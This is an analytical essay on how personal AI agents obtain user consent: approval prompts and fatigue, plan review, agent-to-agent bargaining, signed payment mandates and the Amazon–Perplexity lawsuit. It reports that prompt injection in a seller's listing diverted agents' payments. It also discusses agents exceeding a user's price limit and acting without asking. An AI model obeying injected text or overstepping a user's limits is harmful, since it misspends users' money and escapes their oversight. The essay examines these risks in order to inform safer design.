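Correctly predicting that someone would agree is not the same as having their agreement. Someone who takes a neighbour's ladder without asking doesn't have permission, even if the neighbour would certainly have lent it. Asking gives the neighbour a chance to refuse, set a condition or change his mind. Collaborative filtering makes the problem slightly worse, because other people's choices then help decide what happens to the user's data.

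The study itself gives this objection some support. On average, participants wanted the assistant to ask again next time for more than half of the requests. Wu and colleagues left those answers out of the test, so the accuracy figures cover only requests for which people gave a permanent answer. Even among these, the combined version predicted "always" for about 15% of the requests people had answered "never".

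People's actual answers are also an imperfect guide. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed the data it requested, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A program that learned from such answers would repeat the mistake without giving the user another chance to notice it.

Wu and colleagues propose that the assistant act only on confident predictions and leave uncertain cases to the user, who could also revoke its decisions and correct it. A user who knowingly switches on such an assistant has given real consent for it to use its judgement on routine requests, much as an employer might let a secretary decide which callers get a mobile number. This answers much of the objection, provided that the user understands what they have switched on, which Robb did not when he chose "Allow Always".

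But confidence measures how predictable an answer is, not how much harm a wrong answer could do. One confident mistake about a Social Security number could do more damage than hundreds about favourite films. Wu and colleagues suggest setting the required confidence separately for different users and subjects, and leaving out kinds of data on which people disagree. Their program was already cautious with some sensitive data. It wrongly predicted a refusal for 88% of the requests for payment details that people would always have allowed.

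If an assistant wrongly predicts that a user would refuse to share some data, the mistake is annoying but doesn't override anyone's wishes about who sees their data. The assistant can withhold the data and ask, and the user loses a little time. It could therefore act on predicted refusals fairly freely, and ask before sharing anything the user could not take back.

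## How people use approval prompts, and what makes them trust an assistant

Asking before an irreversible step protects users only if they read the question. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the share at 93%.

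Anthropic published these figures about its own product, and most of the users are programmers. It was also arguing for a feature that replaces most prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to make the prompts look bad. A programmer may answer hundreds of prompts a day, while someone with a calendar agent might see three. The calendar user will probably keep paying attention to prompts for longer, but is more likely to be busy with something else when one arrives.

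A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a careful reader will still approve 97 of every 100 commands if 97 are harmless. To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it.

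Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this loss of attention approval fatigue. The testers had no work of their own to lose, which may explain why they refused so few of the commands overall, but it doesn't explain the decline, because they had just as little to lose at the start. Fatigue may not account for the whole decline, though, because people who click quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

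### Why frequent prompts lose their value

An answer that is nearly always yes tells the agent very little. In information theory, the answer to a question that is equally likely to get a yes or a no carries one bit of information. If the user approves with probability *q*, the average answer carries:

−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*)

With *q* at 0.97, this comes to 0.19 bits. Claude Code also presents plans for approval, and users reject 39% of those, so each answer carries 0.96 bits, about five times as much. In a plan, users can disagree with choices such as the approach, whereas a single command may be one of dozens that look much alike.

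A prompt can still be worth having if a rare refusal prevents a disaster. As a made-up example, suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command and each prompt takes five seconds to answer. A user who caught every dangerous command would spend about 83 minutes answering prompts for each one stopped. At the testers' average catch rate of 13.6%, that becomes about ten hours, and at the 5% they managed late in a session, about 28 hours. That might be worthwhile if the command would have destroyed a month's work, but not if it would have deleted a file with a backup.

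Cutting harmless prompts helps even if people don't read the remaining ones more carefully. If the software dropped nine in ten of the harmless prompts and kept all the dangerous ones, the ten hours in the example would fall to about one. However, it is hard to recognise which prompts are harmless.

Many users have reduced the number of approval prompts themselves. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Matt Robb similarly removed the prompts for his Marketplace messages by choosing "Allow Always".

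Anthropic responded to this problem with auto mode, in which software reviews each action and blocks those that look risky. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August. Anthropic reports that it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with testers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, which is easier when most of the other prompts are gone.

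### From approving each step to watching

Experienced users might approve fewer actions individually because they have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience, at a time when the program asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let everything run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

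More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. More experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users seldom need to interrupt because they check each step beforehand, while experienced users still supervise but let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

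This is plausible, but the two trends could also have separate causes. Anthropic reports them separately, so we can't tell whether the people who switched off approvals are the ones who interrupt. People who dislike the agent may leave before they reach 750 sessions. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 by publication in February had averaged about five sessions a day.

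Users also interrupt the agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted.

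Watching an assistant work is most effective when the user has time to interrupt and the job is short enough to watch to the end. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but by January the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. An errand can also finish too quickly for the user to step in. Andrew's assistant had removed a stranger from the gym's waiting list before he knew it was trying to.

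A possible compromise is for the assistant to announce what it will do and allow the user a limited time to veto it. *Explorations of Autonomy* (Ball and Callaghan, 2012) reproduces an older scale of automation that has this as level 6 of ten, between a computer that offers no help and one that ignores the human. A veto period would have given Andrew a chance to stop the removal. But it treats silence as consent, as Friday's five-minute limit did in the first version of Electric Elves, so it suits actions that the user can reverse later.

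### When the agent stops itself

Claude Code also stops to ask questions when no prompt requires it to. Anthropic reports that on the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. The increase with complexity suggests that the agent can detect its own uncertainty to some degree.

When Claude sorted the reasons for these stops, the most common was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Others were to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%), and to ask for missing passwords or access (12%). Only 11% were requests for approval. At most of the stops, the user therefore had to provide information or make a decision, and couldn't do so by reflexively clicking "yes".

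The count of the agent's questions doesn't measure whether it asked them at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that some may have been unnecessary. An agent that asks often can also miss necessary questions. In the tests by Ning and colleagues, agents missed more than half of the details they needed to ask about.

### An experiment with six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) randomly assigned how involved people were, to test whether involvement makes them better judges of an agent. Usage data can't show this, because users choose how closely to supervise. The study analysed results from 248 participants recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Everyone worked through the same six tasks with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model by then. The assistant wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main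 step into one action. The actions were simulated, so no real money moved.

The study had four groups of about 60 people each. One group could edit the plan before the assistant carried it out. Another could check each action, and then approve it, comment on it or replace it. The third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. The table gives the share of each group that got the correct result.

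| Task | What went wrong without help | Neither | Checked actions | Edited the plan | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make two currency transactions | The plan put both into one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | The plan left out looking up the full card number | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | The plan had an unnecessary last step | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
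| Set and change alarms | Nothing | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book return flights | Nothing | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | The assistant picked the wrong itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Involving participants made no reliable difference on average. Checking actions helped with the trip to Japan, because participants could reject the wrong itinerary, but more than three-quarters of those who checked still ended up with a wrong result. Editing the plan helped a few people with the currency transactions but did harm on other tasks. For example, the plan for the alarms was already correct, and some participants introduced errors when they edited it.

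Involvement also had drawbacks. Participants found the work more demanding when they took part in planning or execution, and they felt less confident about whichever stage they had taken part in. Their overall trust in the assistant did not change significantly. Contrary to what He and colleagues had expected, involvement did not help people trust the assistant when it was right or distrust it when it was wrong.

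### How a plausible plan misleads

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan had two main steps, logging in and making the transactions, and it listed the purchase and the sale under the second. The assistant performed only one action per main step, so it bought the euros but never sold the dollars.

The plan included everything the user had asked for, so comparing it with the request would not reveal the error, which came from how the software would carry out the plan. A tutorial had explained the rule about steps, and participants who could edit the plan had a button for splitting a step, but only about one in eight of those participants got the right result.

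In a study by He and colleagues, participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The two groups that could not edit plans judged the same six, three correct and three flawed. Averaging their published results shows that about 87% trusted the flawed plans, the same share as for the correct ones.

However, a flawed plan did not always lead to a bad result. The assistant usually paid off the credit card correctly despite the missing step, while the correct plan for Japan nearly always ended in the wrong trip. The currency task failed every time for people who couldn't edit the plan, yet between 80% and 89% of them trusted the plan, and more than half still trusted the result after the assistant had carried it out.

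A neat layout may itself make people check less. According to Anthropic data described by The Decoder, when Claude produced a finished item such as a document or a piece of code, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to verify facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. These differences are small, and people may request finished items mostly when they see less need to check.

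The best remedy for the currency error is probably the one He et al. suggest, which is to display the action the agent expects to take beside each step of the plan. A user who read "1. Log in. 2. Buy 10,000 euros" would be much more likely to notice that the sale was missing.

Programmers reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they seem less trusting than He and colleagues' participants. This may be because programmers know their own projects and have to live with the result, whereas the participants received a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. Programmers may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

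Participants' general inclination to trust automated systems best predicted their trust, with a correlation of 0.70, though both measures came from the same questionnaire, which probably inflates that number. The correlation between trust in a particular plan and its quality was only 0.06. People with more experience of automatic assistants trusted this one more, but were slightly worse at telling its correct results from its wrong ones. CALO's test users had reasonably wanted to check its results before letting it act alone, but people can miss errors even when they check.

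### Which tasks people hand over

In research on its own employees, Anthropic found that most use Claude frequently but say they can "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Full delegation is a high bar, since it means handing over work that needs no checking afterwards. In interviews, engineers said they tended to delegate tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring. Many had started with simple tasks and gradually moved to more complex ones.

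Anthropic reports that the Social and Language Technologies Lab studied conversations with Claude and found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of them. They did so most often when seeking professional guidance, particularly on law or money. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves.

The two findings are compatible. Someone who asks Claude to draft a complaint to a landlord has delegated a consequential task but still decides whether to send the letter. A personal assistant agent with access to the user's email could also send the letter, but the conversations don't show how many people would allow that.

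Neither finding shows which actions ordinary users would insist on approving. The closest evidence is Wu and colleagues' study of data sharing, in which participants on average wanted an imagined assistant to ask again next time for more than half of its requests. But they didn't have to answer the resulting prompts, and Claude Code users, who do, approve nearly all of them. People may sincerely want an assistant to ask and still stop reading its questions once they arrive every few minutes.

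Researchers on smart homes faced a similar disagreement over how much control users want. Some wanted residents to program everything themselves, while others wanted the home to learn from its residents and act alone. After an online survey and trials with users, Ball and Callaghan argued that no fixed level suits everyone, because preferences differ widely between people and often change over time. They built a system with four levels of autonomy that the user could adjust:

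- With full autonomy, the home learned from the user's behaviour and wrote its own rules, such as turning on the lights when someone is in the room.
- With high autonomy, it wrote the rules, but the user had to confirm each one before it took effect, and could edit or reject it.
- With low autonomy, the user wrote the rules and could ask for suggestions.
- With no autonomy, the user wrote the rules without help.

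The second setting would suit a personal assistant well. The user confirms the rule about the lights once instead of approving every action, which would mean several prompts a day. The rule is a standing permission, but unlike the one Robb gave Muse, it specifies exactly what will happen and when.

### Trying an assistant, keeping it and giving it authority

People often use "acceptance" for three different things: trying an assistant, continuing to use it, and granting it more authority. Muse's download figures show that people were willing to try it. Evidence of continued use is stronger for Claude Code, whose users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, though some may use it because their employer expects them to. The rise in sessions without manual approval is evidence on whether users grant an assistant more authority.

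One kind of acceptance doesn't guarantee the others. Anthropic's employees use Claude constantly but hand over little work without checking it. Robb gave Muse broad authority during setup, before he had any experience to base his trust on, and largely withdrew that authority after the keyboard sale. Someone else might use an assistant for years and never let it do more than draft replies.

Letting an assistant act without asking is also weak evidence that a user trusts it. Anthropic suggests that automatic approval gradually rises because users steadily come to trust the assistant, but users also switch off prompts because they are tired of them, and the settings look the same either way. A developer could tell the two motives apart by cutting the prompts to one or two a day for a random group of users. If those users still switched them off, fatigue would be a poor explanation.

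Such a comparison is now harder to make with Claude Code because auto mode has become the default, so the share of sessions without manual approval partly reflects Anthropic's choice of settings. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps, so many people outside programming will give an agent more authority without choosing to.

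## Assistants that bargain with other agents and enter other companies' shops

When an assistant bargains with a seller's agent, stopping to ask the user can lose the deal. A user who is looking at the screen can answer in seconds, but one in a meeting may take an hour, and by then the seller's agent could have sold to someone else.

Asking the user can also weaken their bargaining position. If a buyer's agent answers an offer of $105 with "I'll check with my user", the seller learns that the user might accept $105 and has little reason to lower the price. Consulting the user without telling the seller doesn't fully solve this. If the agent usually replies within two seconds, a seller can infer much the same from a four-minute pause.

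### An offer $5 above the limit

Suppose a user wants a second-hand bicycle and has told their agent to pay no more than $100. A seller's agent offers one for $105, and the user's agent must accept, refuse or ask the user.

In this invented example, the agent doesn't know how firm the user's $100 limit is. It estimates a 70% chance that the user picked a round number and would happily pay $105 for a bicycle worth $130 to them, a gain of $25. It estimates a 30% chance that $100 is all the user can spend, in which case paying more would do $40 of harm. Interrupting the user does the equivalent of $1 of harm.

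Accepting is then worth 0.7 × 25 − 0.3 × 40, or $5.50, and refusing is worth $0. If *r* is the chance that the user answers before the offer lapses, asking is worth 17.5*r* − 1 dollars, because the agent buys only if the user says yes. The table is based on an assumed average response time of five minutes, with times distributed as in the Electric Elves model.

| How long the offer stays open | Chance of an answer in time | Ask | Accept | Refuse |
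| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 3% | −$0.43 | $5.50 | $0 |
| 1 minute | 18% | $2.17 | $5.50 | $0 |
| 5 minutes | 63% | $10.06 | $5.50 | $0 |
| 30 minutes | almost 100% | $16.46 | $5.50 | $0 |

Accepting has the highest expected value if the offer lapses within about 2.3 minutes. But the user named a limit, so accepting would exceed the agent's authority. It also relies on a guess about the user's finances. If the chance that the user would happily pay is 50% instead of 70%, the expected value of accepting is −$7.50.

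An agent that keeps to the limit can only ask or refuse, and asking is better if the offer stays open for more than about 18 seconds. With a one-minute offer, keeping to the limit costs this user $3.33 on average, which seems reasonable for a limit the agent always respects.

The agent can also bargain. It could offer $100, or ask the seller to hold the bicycle for an hour to gain time. Saying "I can't go above $100" is useful because it is true, but the agent should say it late in the negotiation, since a seller who hears it at the start won't ask for less.

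Users could make this easier by setting two price limits in advance. For example, the agent might buy without asking at prices up to $100, ask about anything between $100 and $115, and refuse anything higher. The seller should not learn either limit.

### Magentic Marketplace: taking the first offer

Agents don't always use the time they have. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mostly at Microsoft, in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. Eric Horvitz, who led the work on LookOut, was an adviser.

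The customers wanted to order Mexican food or hire a contractor. The smaller markets had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger ones had 100 and 300. A customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with their agents, receive offers and pay. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, and a purchase that lacked any of these counted as a failure. The researchers scored each purchase as:

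utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average. The right meal is then worth $22, and buying it for $9 gives a utility of 13. If the customer pays $9 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they wanted, fit is 0 and the utility is −9.

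With an ordinary keyword search, the agents based on proprietary models did better than a shopper who picks at random among businesses with the right items, and better than one who takes the cheapest without checking the extras. When the search returned only the three best matches, agents based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result.

Customers did worse when the search returned more businesses. With 100 businesses instead of three, their total utility fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, which may have worsened its result. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its choices.

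Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the order in which offers arrived affected the agents' choices. Every model chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some tests. The researchers reported a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first, although in the smallest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, it was 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%).

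They warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving their prices or quality. But taking the first offer is a mistake only if a better one is likely to follow. In a related test of search rankings, the three businesses were identical, and if they were identical here too, the agents lost nothing by choosing quickly. Still, the agents had no reason to hurry, because the scoring didn't penalize waiting. An agent that doesn't compare offers is also unlikely to notice when its user should see two of them.

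### How the agents withstood manipulation

In another test, one business put misleading text in its description. In some versions, it used familiar sales tricks, such as invented restaurant awards, a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers, or a warning that nearby restaurants might cause food poisoning. In others, it used prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the AI model. In one of these, the business announced an emergency and told agents not to contact its competitors.

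Manipulation had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it, though the emergency message had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to manipulate, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Invented awards and reviews also worked on the two open models.

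Asking the user for approval might not help if the agent has been manipulated. If the agent was falsely told that a restaurant has a Michelin listing, its approval prompt would repeat the claim, and the user would have to check it independently.

The agents in the experiment had no users to consult. The researchers gave each agent a complete request and the average price of the items, but real users often leave out details and may not know what something should cost. Agents also could not learn from earlier purchases, so a business that cheated one customer kept its reputation with the next. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly.

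### Project Deal: agents that traded for employees

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco during one week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how the agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then traded on Slack and could not consult their users, even about whether to close a deal.

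Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants learned about this difference, and which market was real, only after completing a survey. The real market used only Opus, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

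The table shows Anthropic's estimates of what difference a stronger agent made.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals per person | About 2 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 7 percentage points higher | No, though close |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | Yes |
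| Satisfaction with deals, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | No |

The median price was $12, so a difference of two or three dollars is considerable. In the real market the average person took part in five or six deals, so a weaker agent would have cost its user about $14. Some gaps were much wider. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

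People with the weaker agent mostly didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one.

The ranking is weak evidence that people couldn't see the disadvantage. With only 28 people, even a real preference for Opus could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The agents also bought and sold different things in each market, so someone might have overpaid with Haiku as their agent and still preferred what they got. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence. The disadvantage would be even harder to notice in an ordinary market, because a seller who gets $38 never learns that another agent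 would have got $65.

Instructions to bargain hard did not significantly affect whether items sold or at what price. Users might therefore benefit more from a stronger model than from a tougher prompt, although hard bargaining may work better among strangers than among colleagues.

### What the agents could have asked

Claude bought one participant a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude had guessed his taste well, but asking him one question would have prevented the purchase, and there was time to ask because the market was open for a week.

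Another agent began its search for a bicycle by announcing that it could pay up to $100. The seller, also represented by Opus, asked for $75, and they settled on $65, so the announcement did no visible harm. A less friendly seller might have asked for $100. The agent could have asked its user before the sale whether to mention the budget, or kept it private by default.

Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should be deployed in the real world with this little human involvement. Because the agents couldn't ask their users questions, the experiment doesn't show whether asking would have improved the deals or lost them. The traders were volunteers spending money their employer gave them, and they would meet to hand over the goods, so nobody had much reason to cheat. Of those asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service, which is encouraging, but they work for the company that makes the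 agent and aren't typical customers.

### Signed mandates: how a seller can check the user's consent

In Project Deal, a seller could ask a colleague whether they really wanted the snowboard. An online shop usually can't ask the buyer, so it needs another way to know that an agent has permission to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an attempt to provide one. According to Bansal and colleagues, Google developed it with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal.

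AP2 records what the user has authorised in digital mandates. Each carries a cryptographic signature, so anyone who checks it can detect later changes. In the first version, an Intent Mandate set the conditions under which an agent could buy something, and a Cart Mandate recorded the user's approval of an exact basket. The current version has a Checkout Mandate for what the user is buying and a linked Payment Mandate for paying for it.

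Suppose a user asks for a kettle and stays available to approve the purchase. AP2's *Life of a Transaction* describes the early steps in the first version, and Eco, a vendor, summarises the later ones in version 0.2. Together they come to this:

1. The agent finds a kettle and puts it in a basket, and the shop signs the basket to commit to its contents and price.
2. The agent prepares the two mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls instead of an AI agent.
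3. The screen shows the user what they are agreeing to, and the user signs.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to whoever holds the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet. The wallet checks the mandate and returns a credential for this payment.
5. The agent gives the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the basket is the one it signed, and takes payment.

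The shop and the user can keep the receipts and mandates as evidence in case of a dispute. The trusted surface is valuable because the agent can't misdescribe the purchase on it. If the agent put two kettles in the basket by mistake, the user would see both before signing, but might sign anyway if they had stopped reading prompts.

Worldline, a payment processor, gives the example of a user who wants an agent to buy limited-edition sneakers when they go on sale the following Tuesday. The user signs a mandate in advance (an "open mandate" in the current version of AP2) that lets the agent buy them from one shop for less than €250. On Tuesday the agent fills a basket, and the shop signs it and requests a mandate. The agent then finds an open mandate whose conditions fit the basket and uses it to complete the payment, without the user having to do anything that day.

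The shop signs the basket, committing to a price, before the agent selects a mandate. This protects the user if the mandate reveals that they would have paid €249. But a shop that remembered the limit could take advantage of it on the user's next purchase.

A mandate could also settle the case of the $105 bicycle. If the user has signed only a mandate with a $100 limit, it doesn't cover the purchase, and the agent needs a new signature. The limit would then hold even if the model decided that the user wouldn't mind paying more.

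Worldline says that the signature gives a shop "cryptographic certainty" that the agent may act. The signature can prove that the user signed those conditions, but not that the user understood them or that they were complete. The sneaker mandate in the example has no shoe size, and it isn't clear whether €250 includes delivery. A cryptographic signature on Matt Robb's "Always" permission would not have stopped a stranger from coming to collect the keyboard.

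AP2 is still in development. Working groups at FIDO, an industry body for authentication standards, will continue standardising it, according to AP2. Even a perfect mandate doesn't require a shop to admit the agent.

### Amazon against Perplexity: entering a shop that objects

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional assistant can log in to the user's Amazon account and place orders. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that such products were not welcome in its store, and it repeated this after the assistant appeared there. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

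In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts with users' permission but without Amazon's. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the ban on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider whether agents may enter online platforms for their users, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

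In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Judge Smith, 2026), Amazon argued that Perplexity's assistant acts for Perplexity as well as for the user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which determine its next action. In Amazon's view, this makes the assistant's actions Perplexity's own, unlike those of an ordinary browser that only displays pages.

Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 case against Power Ventures, a company that sent messages through Facebook with its users' permission. The same appeals court held Power Ventures liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. On that reasoning, a user's permission is not enough once the platform has objected.

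Perplexity replied that its computers never access Amazon's, and that the user's browser requests each page while the assistant works with what the browser has already received. It compared this to Apple's Safari filling in the user's address at checkout. It also argued that the assistant is software with no intentions beyond what the user tells it to do.

The judges had found it hard to choose a comparison. At the June hearing, one suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key that it then uses to enter Amazon's computers, according to a news report on Stockopedia. But the judges accepted Perplexity's account. Smith concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, so Perplexity probably doesn't enter them at all. He added that Amazon's reading of the law might expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

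The court found that Perplexity had probably not entered the shop, so it didn't have to decide whether a user's permission overrides a shop's objection. The Power Ventures decision still stands. Amazon can also still restrict agents through its customer terms, in which case a customer who sends one may be breaking those terms.

The result also depends on how Comet works. Meta's Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so if it contacts a shop from there, Meta would find it harder to argue that only the user's own computer had accessed the shop. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Muse from its store in September.

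Amazon has good reasons to want some control. At a minimum, it wanted Perplexity to identify its assistant when it visited, which Perplexity had chosen not to do. A shop that can recognise agents can watch for mistakes and security problems, though it can also block them. Amazon may also have commercial motives, since it sells its own AI shopping tools. Perplexity claims that Amazon really objects because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising.

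### The latest ruling

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left its decision in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, alleging that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the appeals court.

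Perplexity asked the district court in November to dismiss the new complaint. At the hearing, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The latest ruling, reported on 1 December, removed parts of the complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon must still prove those claims. The August decision depended on which computers contacted Amazon's, so the outcome could differ from one device to another.

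### Who is bound when an agent buys by mistake

If an agent orders ten kettles instead of one, the user will probably have to deal with the order. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, says that electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The act lets people undo some errors they make when dealing with someone else's software, but it doesn't clearly cover mistakes by their own agent, so the user may have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

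It is less certain whether the user can then recover the money from the agent's developer. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, the August decision suggests that developers are not automatically responsible for what their agents do, even when they supply the instructions for a task. But Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including under tort law, which covers compensation for harm. A user whose agent ignored a clear limit would presumably have a better case than one who had never set a limit.

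Signed mandates would at least show which of these had happened. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, an unsigned summary, reports that AP2's specification includes an illustrative table of who should bear a loss, which separates wrong purchases the user approved from those the user didn't approve. Such a table can guide card companies in settling disputes, but it doesn't bind a court.
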